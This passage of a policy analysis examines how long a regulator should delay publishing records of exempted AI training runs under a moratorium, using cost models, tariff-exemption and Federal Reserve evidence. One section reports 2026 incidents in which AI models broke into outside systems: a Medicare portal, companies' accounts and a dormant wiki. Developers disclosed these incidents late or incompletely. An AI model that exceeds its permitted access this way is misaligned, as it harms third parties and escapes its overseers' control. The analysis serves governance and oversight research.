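The objection is strong for technical methods, so the four-month figure is a poor guide to when a regulator should publish them under a strict ban. Nobody will know the right figure until such a ban has been in force for some time. The objection is much weaker for the rest of the record. A run's purpose and the holder's name stop being secret when the run's owner starts selling the model, whether or not anyone else is doing research. A developer's costs and schedule go out of date as it moves on to other work.

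### Security details that expire

Some security details become harmless at a particular moment. A plan for moving weights between two buildings is nearly useless to a thief once the move is finished. A password stops working when an engineer replaces it. The layout of a data centre is useful to an intruder until the owner rebuilds or closes the site. That could take many years, because a company would probably use the same building for its next permitted run.

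Computer security experts have long argued that a system should not depend on such secrets. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew its design, and Hall and colleagues describe how the principle spread to computer security in general. They accept that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but object to relying on it as the main protection, because outsiders cannot find and report flaws in a design they have never seen.

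Under the principle, a regulator could disclose which security standard a site had to meet and whether it passed its inspections, while still keeping the floor plans and the location of the weights confidential. If publishing the name of the standard would endanger the weights, the protection was too weak to justify the exemption.

### Security details that grow more dangerous

Other details become more useful to an attacker over time. Suppose an exempted run of 5e24 FLOP produces a model with dangerous abilities and the regulator publishes the full method. Repeating the run on sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would take about 20 years. At the slowest rate of improvement in *The Closing Window*, the computation needed would fall 27-fold in three years, and the same chips could then repeat the run in about nine months. Cheaper chips would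 shorten this further, although a ban that also controlled chip production might prevent prices from falling.

The half-life formula doesn't fit a detail that becomes more dangerous over time, because it assumes that danger declines. If the danger doubled every two years, it would be four times as great after four years, so a fixed delay would only postpone publication to a time when it would do more harm.

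However, publishing an old method that is cheap to use does not always add to the danger. If newer and better methods are already public, as is usual in a race, an attacker will use those and have little need of the record. Publication could do the most harm under a moratorium that stopped research but not the illegal purchase of chips, because the old method might remain the best available while more people acquired the chips to use it.

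Dangerous AI abilities can spread within months when nothing restricts them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared the hacking abilities of open models with those of earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

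AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack on their own. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms a real attacker would face.

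In October 2026 Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months on its index of hacking ability, using the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag may not stay short. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its findings do not predict whether open models will repeat them. It also cautioned against applying the figures to abilities other than hacking.

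Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The same ability also gets cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 came out. On the tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for the closed Opus 4.5.

Today, a regulator would gain little from keeping the training method of a model that is good at hacking secret for years, because people could soon download a comparable model. But under a moratorium that also stopped the developers of open models, the exempted model might be the only one of its kind, and its training record might be the only description of how to make another.

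Better AI also lets readers do more with the same text. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so the flaws they revealed could still be exploited. A future system might similarly use the remaining parts of a training record to reconstruct what a regulator had removed. An official deciding whether a redacted method is safe to publish has to consider what readers will be able to do with it in five years, which is very hard to predict.

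### The research restrictions in the MIRI draft

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues want governments to stop research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement harder to verify. They give research into general-purpose AI capabilities as an example, and possibly the design of better AI chips. Another example is decentralised training, which spreads one run over many separate groups of computers and could let an evader avoid any large site that inspectors would notice. Governments would ban some of this research outright and allow the rest under monitoring, but Scher and colleagues do not try to settle which projects would belong in each group.

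Without such restrictions, a limit on FLOP would weaken quickly. At the slowest rate in *The Closing Window*, a model that takes 1e25 FLOP to train today would take only 1e24 in a little over two years and 1e22 in a little over six. The draft requires no permission below 1e22 FLOP. At the fastest rate, these reductions would take about seven months and 20 months. The paper concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

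A regulator that published an efficient new method would weaken its own limit and might release something the law forbade the developer to publish. Scher lists official review of research before publication as one possible way to verify the restrictions. He cites the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides otherwise. A law on exemptions would need to specify whether such a rule overrides the promised publication date.

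Publication could also make secret projects harder to detect. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of monitored training runs for AI methods that are relevant to frontier AI but not already known. Such a method might be a sign that its owner had done illegal research elsewhere. If the regulator had published the same method, the owner could claim to have taken it from the public record, even if a secret project had discovered it independently.

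Secrecy would not keep methods out of reach forever. According to Scher, an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would leave twice that much computing power unmonitored, so a determined group could rediscover many methods in secret. But it could not easily find out which of them work in a large run. The record of an exempted run would show this, so the full-scale results are more sensitive than a list of the ideas the developer tried.

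*The Closing Window* rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A regulator that keeps a harmless method secret can correct the mistake by publishing it a year later, but it can't withdraw a dangerous method once it's public. This is a good reason for caution about publishing methods, but officials could use the same argument to keep almost anything secret, as the history of secrecy orders on inventions suggests. The regulator should rely on this argument only when it can explain how a particular detail would help someone evade the ban.

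Many exempted runs might contain no sensitive details. A company that trains a medical model, for example, may use only public methods. Inspectors could check this during the run, using the review that Scher proposes. If they found nothing new, the regulator could publish nearly the whole technical record after a fixed delay.

### Dates, events and indefinite secrecy

The division below is an inference from how each part of the record seems to gain or lose value. No regulator has tested it.

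| Part of the record | When it stops being sensitive | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the run, holder and purpose | Mostly when the model goes on sale, but never very sensitive | Fixed date, as early as the day of the grant |
| Compute used | Within months | Fixed date |
| Methods already known to the public, data sources and ordinary test results | Within months in a race, perhaps later under a ban | Fixed date, probably later than for compute |
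| Ways around the model's safeguards | When the developer fixes them or withdraws the model | Event |
| Location and protection of the weights | When the owner moves the weights or closes the site | Event |
| New methods that save much computation or help evade monitoring | Unknown, and they may become more dangerous | Indefinite withholding, with regular review |

The exact purpose of a training run may need to be withheld at first if it would reveal a product long before launch. The regulator could then publish only the general ground for the exemption, such as medicine, and leave the specific disease or device for the full record. Competitors would learn little from this, but outsiders could still see what kind of permission the company had received.

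Deleting the weights would be a poor trigger for disclosure. *The Closing Window* argues that once others know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has destroyed every copy. Inspectors could more easily confirm that a site had closed or that the owner had moved the weights elsewhere. If the owner released the weights publicly, their location would no longer matter, though details of the building might still help someone steal the next model.

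The regulator should review each withheld method again before releasing it, even if the moratorium has ended. Governments would presumably end the moratorium only when they believed that advanced AI could be developed safely, and more people could then lawfully use the information, which are both reasons to release the methods at that point. But the moratorium might also end because the states enforcing it fell out, and publishing the methods then would help everyone who wanted to restart the race.

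## When outside scrutiny comes too late

As a training record loses its commercial value, outsiders also lose their chance to act on it. An authority can stop a run only while it is under way, but it may be able to fine the company years later. A response's remedy window is the period in which it can still work. Some windows close within weeks of the grant and others stay open for years, so a disclosure delay can rule out some responses and barely affect others.

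### How long a run lasts

The time available to stop a run depends on its length. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It also estimated that a run of more than about nine months wastes money, and that frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029. If runs reach the limit in May 2027 and lengthen at the same rate until then, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last about seven and a half months.

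This is a projection from estimates for 38 models, because developers rarely say when a run started and ended. Some known runs were much shorter. DeepSeek reported that it pre-trained its V3 model in less than two months in 2024, using 2,048 chips and roughly 3e24 FLOP. Exempted runs might often be about that size. At half their peak speed, 4,000 H100s would need about 29 days for 5e24 FLOP.

The nine-month limit exists because chips and methods improve while a run is under way. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and must choose its chips and methods at the start. A run of L years gives it more computation, but it must start earlier, with worse technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful computation is proportional to:

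L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. These rates make g about 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

A moratorium that slowed research would make longer training runs worthwhile. If algorithms stopped improving and only chips got better, the best length would rise to about 40 months. Developers have other reasons to finish sooner, such as wanting to sell the model, but exempted runs could well last longer than frontier runs do today. Inspectors and the public would then have more time to stop one.

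### From application to release

The calendar below is illustrative because nobody has run an exemption system. The exemption is granted in month 0. The smaller run takes about a month to pre-train, and the length of the longer run follows Epoch AI's trend. Each developer releases its model four months after training ends, about as long as Anthropic held back Mythos.

| Stage | Smaller run | Longer run |
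|---|---|---|
| Application | The month before the grant | The month before the grant |
| Pre-training | Months 0 to 1 | Months 0 to 7 |
| Later training | Months 1 to 3 | Months 7 to 9 |
| Internal use | From month 2 | From month 8 |
| Public release | Month 7 | Month 13 |

Outsiders could do most while a company is applying for an exemption, when an objection might prevent a bad decision. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before a frontier run begins, companies share its expected start date, end date and FLOP. Until recently, he notes, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Early notice would let them prepare security measures and schedule tests. Belfield accepts that rivals might use the dates to change their own release plans, so he would weigh this risk against the public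 benefit and share some details only with governments.

After granting an exemption, the authority can respond to an abuse in six main ways. It can stop the run, bar the company from using the model internally, or seal the weights, which means storing them where nobody can run the model without an inspector's consent. It can also refuse the company's next exemption, punish those responsible, or change the rules for later applicants.

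The table shows how much of each window would remain if the public learned of the abuse 3, 6, 12 or 18 months after the grant. Where two answers appear, the first is for the smaller run. The table assumes that the company releases the weights publicly, that it would receive its next exemption in month 15, that penalties have a five-year time limit, and that the moratorium lasts ten years.

| Response | Window closes when | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
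|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Training ends | None; 6 months | None; 3 months | None | None |
| Bar internal use | Internal use begins | None; 5 months | None; 2 months | None | None |
| Seal the weights | The company releases them | 4 months; 10 months | 1 month; 7 months | None; 1 month | None |
| Refuse the next exemption | The authority grants it | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | None |
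| Punish the holder | The time limit expires | 4 years 9 months | 4 years 6 months | 4 years | 3 years 6 months |
| Change the rules | The moratorium ends | 9 years 9 months | 9 years 6 months | 9 years | 8 years 6 months |

For the smaller run, disclosure after even three months comes too late to stop the training. After twelve months, the authority can no longer prevent any of the harm from that model and can only punish the holder or protect against the next abuse. If the delay started at the end of the run, the authority would have three months less to act on the smaller run and nine months less on the longer one.

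In some cases, the chance to intervene shrinks gradually. An authority can order a company to stop using a model after a year of internal use, but the company keeps what it learned in that year. Even after release, the authority can seal a model's weights if the company sells the model only as an online service and nobody has copied the weights. Refusing the next exemption works only against a company that wants one, and a firm that needed a single medical model might not.

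The authority would have more time than the public, since its inspectors could see the record from the first day, and confidential reviewers might see it too. The windows in the table matter most when these insiders have missed the abuse or taken part in it.

### Internal use before release

A developer can benefit from a model long before selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, creating training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's systems. A model with hidden faults could distort safety research or put errors into the data that trains its successor, and sealing the faulty model later would not repair the successor.

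The gains from internal use may be large. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff estimated Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average, and that they used the model widely during the later stages of its own development. Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast doesn't make discoveries four times as fast. But even if research ran only 1.5 times as fast overall, a company that used an improperly exempted model for twelve months would gain six extra months of work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

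A moratorium that banned frontier research would remove some of this benefit. The company could still use the model for permitted research or other business, or use it illegally in ways that are harder to detect than a large training run. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would help by leaving more time to bar internal research.

Current rules give the public little information about this stage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither this law nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about internal use developers should make public. They suggest that a company immediately tell regulators how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell the public after a "short delay" of unspecified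 length. They also suggest that it report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

A model can also harm outsiders while it is still internal. In June 2026, an OpenAI model that the company never meant to release broke into an Australian government website.

### How late the incidents of 2026 came to light

Several developers discovered in 2026 that their models had entered other organisations' computers during training or testing. None of these security incidents broke the terms of an exemption, but they are the best available evidence of how long news of a problem inside an AI company takes to reach the people affected.

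Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct a breach by an OpenAI model. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September.

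The email went to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it.

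The government therefore waited 83 days for notice, and the public waited 97. At least 29 of those days passed after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the government's wait as one day longer because it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a later statement in which the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Investigators often correct their first findings, but a regulator that closed its case after the email would have had the wrong facts.

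KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists other cases from the same year. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding login details in a public repository in the other two. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the Claude incidents dated back to April.

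| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Lag | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | 19 June | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | 83 days; 97 days | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister told the public |
| Gemini in three companies | May | 18 September | About four months | Google, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal* |
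| Claude in three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to four months | Anthropic, after its own review |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | July | July | About a week from detection to OpenAI's announcement | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later identified its agents |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed the attack on its own systems and did not have to wait for OpenAI to tell it. The victims of an abusive exemption would usually be unable to detect it themselves. They might include a competitor whose own application failed, which would have no logs to check and would depend on inspectors, employees or the published record.

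Reporters also uncovered incidents that companies had kept quiet. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. That judgement may have been honest, but outsiders could not assess it until they knew about the takeover.

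On 16 September, OpenAI set its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, it aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including all incidents that affect a third party, have no fixed timetable, although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice of third-party incidents as soon as possible. None of the six reports OpenAI released that day mentioned the Medicare breach, which it had reported to the agency six days earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the six described an incident from October 2025, about eleven months earlier, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet to cite it as a source.

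In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI was reviewing its tests dating back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

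These lags probably understate the problem, because nobody can count the incidents that remain undiscovered. In those cases, OpenAI and Anthropic needed weeks to search huge numbers of runs for accidents they had not noticed, whereas a company that lied in its application would know at once and have every reason to stay silent. A publication date alone would not solve this, since a record published six months after the grant might omit a violation that inspectors found in the seventh month.

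### What outsiders found in tariff exemptions

Exemptions from American tariffs are a better test of what outsiders can learn from official decisions. When the Trump administration imposed new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative to exclude particular products. The office published the requests, other companies' comments and its decisions, so researchers could compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

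*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas, compares the decisions on about 7,000 exemption applications from publicly listed companies with those companies' political donations. About 15 per cent of the applications were approved. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of approval, or about a quarter of the average approval rate. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a fall of about 3 points.

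Donors may differ from other companies in ways that affect their applications, such as having better lawyers. But good lawyers should help a company whichever party it supports, so they cannot easily explain why donations to Democrats were associated with a lower chance of exemption. The pattern is what one would expect if officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents, though it does not prove that anyone traded an exemption for a donation.

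The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the same programme in July 2021. It found that the trade office had received about 53,000 requests between 2018 and 2020 and refused 87 per cent of them. The office had not fully documented its internal procedures for deciding requests, so it could not be sure that its reviewers had treated similar ones alike. The GAO could read internal files that the professors could not, but its report covered procedure and did not test whether donors' requests succeeded more often.

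Public records also leave out private conversations. In October 2019, the Commerce Department's inspector general warned of an appearance of improper influence in a separate programme that exempted companies from steel and aluminium tariffs. Officials had communicated with interested companies off the record, and there seemed to be an unofficial way to appeal. Readers of the published requests and decisions would not have known about either.

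The GAO reported three years after the first of the tariffs on Chinese goods, and the professors' paper appeared in a journal later still. Exclusions usually lasted one year, although the office extended some, so most companies had received the full benefit of theirs before anyone published an analysis. An 18-month delay in public disclosure would have pushed these findings back further.

A moratorium would also produce far fewer decisions. A researcher would need about 1,400 applications in each of two equal groups to detect a difference between approval rates of 15 and 19 per cent by the usual statistical standards. An AI regulator might receive a few dozen a year, so outsiders would have to compare individual cases closely. That makes the reasons for each decision more important than they were for tariffs.

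Favouritism could also be worth more to a company in AI than it was under the tariffs on Chinese goods, because a training exemption would benefit only its holder. A tariff exclusion covered a product, so competitors that imported the same product benefited too.

### Whether late exposure deters

Publication that comes too late to stop an abuse may still prevent it, if people expect to suffer for it later. For somebody who weighs gains against losses, the prospect of exposure is enough of a deterrent if:

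p × F × e^(−ρT) ≥ G

Here, p is the chance of exposure, F is the penalty, G is the gain from the abuse and T is the delay in years. The rate ρ measures how much less a loss matters to the person for each year it is delayed. At a ρ of 0.1, a loss one year away counts for about 90 per cent of the same loss today.

Suppose a company would gain 20 points from an abusive exemption, the penalty is 100 points and the chance of exposure is 30 per cent. With no delay, the expected penalty is 30 points, so the company should comply. If its ρ is 0.1, the expected penalty is still 25.8 points after an 18-month delay, and it falls to 20 points, equal to the gain, only after about four years.

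An official may be much harder to deter. If the main penalty is dismissal, it has no effect on someone who has already left. Officials who leave at a constant rate of 0.4 a year stay for two and a half years on average. Adding this rate raises an official's ρ from the ordinary 0.1 to 0.5. With the same gain and penalty, exposure no longer deters the official if it is delayed by more than about ten months.

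| Delay | Expected penalty for the company (ρ = 0.1) | Expected penalty for the official (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 months | 29.3 | 26.5 |
| 6 months | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| 12 months | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| 18 months | 25.8 | 14.2 |

Delay can also lower the chance of exposure, perhaps from 30 to 20 per cent, if files disappear and witnesses forget. The expected penalty would then be below 20 points after any delay, even for the company. In this example, losing evidence would weaken deterrence more than the company's impatience would, so preserving the record matters as much as the publication date. In a similar finding about crime, Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more reliably than longer sentences do.

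The gain can also grow during the delay. If the company earns one more point for every month it uses the model in secret, its gain overtakes the expected penalty after about eight months. A legislator could require the company to surrender whatever it earned from the model, with interest from the date of the abuse. The interest would cancel much of the benefit of paying late, if the company still exists and can pay.

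Existing penalties are far too small to be an effective deterrent. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure and no delay, a fine of that size deters only abuses worth less than $300,000. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. Losing the right to future exemptions might deter companies of this size more than any likely fine.

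The formula assumes that people calculate whether lying is worth the risk, which they often don't. Some would never lie to a regulator, and others would convince themselves that their capability run was safety research. The formula also requires a value for p, which nobody can know until an exemption system has operated for some years. It is therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how much abuse would occur.

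### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Evidence that people change their behaviour when they expect publication years later comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the group within the Federal Reserve that sets American interest rates. Its members had believed that staff erased the recordings of their meetings after preparing the minutes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts of past meetings existed. The Federal Reserve then decided to publish transcripts with a five-year delay.

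Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the effects in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), using transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman (1987 to 2006). They used a computer program to sort the words spoken into topics, and measured what each member talked about and how closely it followed what others said. They compared how newer and longer-serving members changed after 1993. Publication should affect newer members more, because they have more of their careers ahead of them and less settled reputations.

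Newer members seem to have prepared better. When the committee discussed the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to experienced colleagues. But when the committee turned to interest rates, they took less part in the debate and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as conformity, since a member who agrees with the chairman is less likely to look foolish five years later.

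To compare the two effects, they measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others said afterwards. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. The measure covers only influence on topics, so it cannot show whether the committee set better interest rates. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings once they knew about publication.

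The study is good evidence that a five-year delay doesn't remove the effect of publication on officials who care about their reputations. It is weaker evidence about people who intend to break the rules. Committee members knew that the public would read their words under their names, whereas a dishonest official might hope that nobody would recognise the abuse in a published file. The study also measured care and openness in discussion, and there was no fraud to measure.

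Conformity among inspectors could be a serious problem when exemptions are later disclosed. In the appendix to the MIRI draft, either an American or a Chinese inspector can refuse a training run alone. That safeguard works only if junior inspectors are willing to object. An inspector who expected the discussion to become public might prepare more thoroughly but agree with a senior colleague, particularly if most applications turned out to be harmless and an objection would look foolish later. A regulator could reduce this pressure by publishing the reasons for a decision without attributing comments to individuals, but outsiders would then find it harder to tell which official had pushed for a bad exemption.

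### Time limits and officials who have left

A disclosure has little force if it comes too late for the law to permit a penalty. In the United States, the government generally has five years to seek a civil fine, and most federal crimes have the same limit. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that for civil fines in fraud cases, the five years start when the fraud happens, even if the government discovers it much later. If a company lied in its application and the record appeared 18 months after the grant, prosecutors and regulators would have about three and a half years left. That is probably enough for a simple case, though the GAO's tariff audit shows that three years can pass quickly.

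The moratorium law could instead start the time limit when the authority publishes the full record, just as outsiders have 36 months from publication to ask a court for the name behind a suspicious tax ruling. Or it could follow European competition law, where the limit for a continuing offence starts only when the offence ends. Under a similar rule, a company that kept using an illegally trained model would stay liable.

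Legislators would need to settle the time limit for prosecution before granting the first exemption. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that a legislature cannot revive a criminal prosecution after the time limit has expired. If the public found a crime in a six-year-old record and the limit had already expired, a new law could not allow a prosecution.

Officials can escape some penalties, such as dismissal or demotion, by leaving the agency. At the rate in the example above, about 45 per cent of the officials who approved an exemption would have left within 18 months, and others might resign shortly before publication. William Belknap, the American secretary of war, resigned in 1876 just before the House of Representatives impeached him for taking bribes. The Senate voted that it could still try him, but acquitted him because many senators doubted they had power over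 a man who had left office.

Other penalties can still apply after an official leaves office, such as prosecution or a fine within the legal time limit. A law could also bar anyone who helped grant an abusive exemption from future public posts. Until the records were public, it could stop officials from working for companies whose applications they had approved, because a well-paid job is an obvious way to reward a favour. Honest officials would lose some job opportunities, and a long disclosure delay would make this restriction harder to justify.

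Officials cannot be penalized after they die. The CIA officer George Joannides died in 1990, and the agency released its files on his work with Cuban exiles 35 years later. Historians could then correct the record, but nobody could question him about it.

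## Choosing the length of the delay

How long a regulator should wait before publishing a training record depends largely on whether the record becomes less sensitive faster than outsiders lose the ability to act on it. The new model below illustrates this trade-off with invented inputs. It can show how the best delay changes with the assumptions, but not which assumptions are true.

### A simple cost model

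Suppose that a regulator publishes the whole record T months after granting an exemption. The cost is:

L(T) = S × 2^(−T/h) + pH × (1 − 2^(−T/r))

The first part is the damage from publication. S is the loss if the record appears at once, including the developer's lost advantage and any help to thieves or evaders, and h is the half-life of the secret. The second part is the harm that publication comes too late to prevent. Here p is the chance that the exemption is abusive, and H is the harm that prompt scrutiny could prevent if it is. If p is 0.2 and H is 300 points, the expected harm pH is 60 points. The amount that scrutiny can still prevent halves every r months.

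Publishing immediately causes a loss of S, because it gives up the secret's full value but none of the benefit of scrutiny, while never publishing causes a loss of pH.

To find the cheapest delay, it helps to turn the half-lives into monthly rates, a = ln 2 / h and b = ln 2 / r. The cost is then:

L(T) = S × e^(−aT) + pH × (1 − e^(−bT))

Waiting slightly longer changes the cost at the rate:

L′(T) = b × pH × e^(−bT) − a × S × e^(−aT)

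The first term is the extra harm that nobody can prevent any more, and the second is the value that the secret loses in the meantime. Waiting pays as long as the second term is larger. The two are equal when e^((a−b)T) = aS / (b × pH), and taking logarithms gives:

T* = ln(aS / (b × pH)) / (a − b)

This is the best delay only if a > b and aS > b × pH. The first condition means that the secret fades faster than the power to act. The second means that, on the first day, waiting does more good than harm. If a > b but the second condition fails, waiting does more harm than good from the start, and the regulator should publish immediately.

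If b > a, the regulator should publish immediately when S is less than pH and never publish when S is greater. An intermediate delay is never the best choice because the power to act disappears first, and after that, waiting longer protects the secret while doing almost no further harm. The same rule applies if the two rates are equal.

### Three worked cases

In all three cases, the secret starts out worth 100 points, and its value halves every four months. An r of 12 months might suit a case where the main responses are fines and denying the company its next exemption. An r of two months suits a case where almost everything depends on stopping a short training run.

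| Case | At once | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | Never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 12, pH = 60 | 100 | 69 | 53 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 13.9 months |
| r = 12, pH = 200 | 100 | 91 | 94 | 113 | 134 | 200 | 3.5 months |
| r = 2, pH = 200 | 100 | 189 | 210 | 209 | 204 | 200 | None |

In the first case, the secret retains about a tenth of its value after 13.9 months, while outsiders can still prevent nearly half of the harm. The total loss is about 42 points and hardly changes for delays between 12 and 18 months, so a regulator could choose a round number without adding much to it.

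Raising the expected harm to 200 cuts the best delay to 3.5 months. Publishing after 18 months now loses 134 points, more than publishing immediately would. With these half-lives, each doubling of the expected harm shortens the best delay by six months, and once the expected harm reaches 300, any delay is worse than publishing immediately.

In the third case, b is greater than a. The loss climbs to about 213 points for an eight-month delay, then slowly falls for longer delays. An 18-month delay produces a loss of 204 points, about twice that of immediate publication. The record stays secret throughout the period when it could have helped, and publishing it still does some damage.

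The result is also sensitive to the secret's half-life, h. If h in the first case rises from four months to eight, the best delay grows from 14 months to nearly 32. If h rises to 40 months, as it might under a ban that also stopped most research, b is greater than a and never publishing becomes the best option in the model, with a loss of 60 points against 100. A strict moratorium could therefore remove the argument for a medium delay, at least for technical methods.

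Some secrets keep their full value until a certain date and then become worthless, as a film's script does when the film opens. *An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* (2020), which studies when breaking a code is profitable, allows for this pattern and two others, in which a secret keeps its value forever or loses it at a steady rate.

If a training record followed the last pattern and became worthless when the model went on sale in month 7, the only sensible times to publish would be immediately or in month 7. With an r of 12 and a pH of 60, waiting until month 7 would forfeit only 20 points. With an r of 2 and a pH of 200, waiting would forfeit 182, and the regulator should publish immediately despite the resulting loss.

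### Publishing a notice first

The model so far treats the record as a single document. A regulator can often do better by publishing a short notice immediately and the full record later.

Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) classifies government secrets partly by how many people know they exist. A secret is deep if a small group of officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow if the public knows what kind of information it is being denied. A notice turns a deep secret into a shallow one. This matters in practice because people struggle to request information they do not know exists (Unredacted, *What is deep secrecy*, 2010).

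*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar division for reports by outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. A contract could let the developer block publication of the evaluators' findings but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. Google's Project Zero divides its reports on software flaws in the same way.

Suppose that in the third case, an immediate notice costs the developer 5 of the 100 points. Rivals, journalists and rejected applicants can now object while the run is under way, and this cuts the remaining pH from 200 to 60. The full record, with an S of 95, follows at 18 months:

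5 + 95 × 2^(−18/4) + 60 × (1 − 2^(−18/2)) ≈ 5 + 4 + 60 = 69

The total cost is about a third less than the cost of publishing everything immediately, and a third of the cost of an 18-month delay without a notice. Nearly all of the gain depends on the assumption that the notice works. The notice would have to cut pH from 200 to below about 91 for this option to beat publishing everything immediately.

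### What a useful notice contains

Drug companies have shown how easily a notice can fail this test. In 2005 they were under pressure to register clinical trials publicly before starting them. In May that year, according to Cancer World (2017), Merck identified the treatment only as "investigational drug" or something similarly vague in 120 of its 132 registered trials. Medical journal editors objected, and by October Merck had named the drug in all 52 of its new trials and all but one of the old ones, while GlaxoSmithKline was still using vague entries for 20 per cent of its trials.

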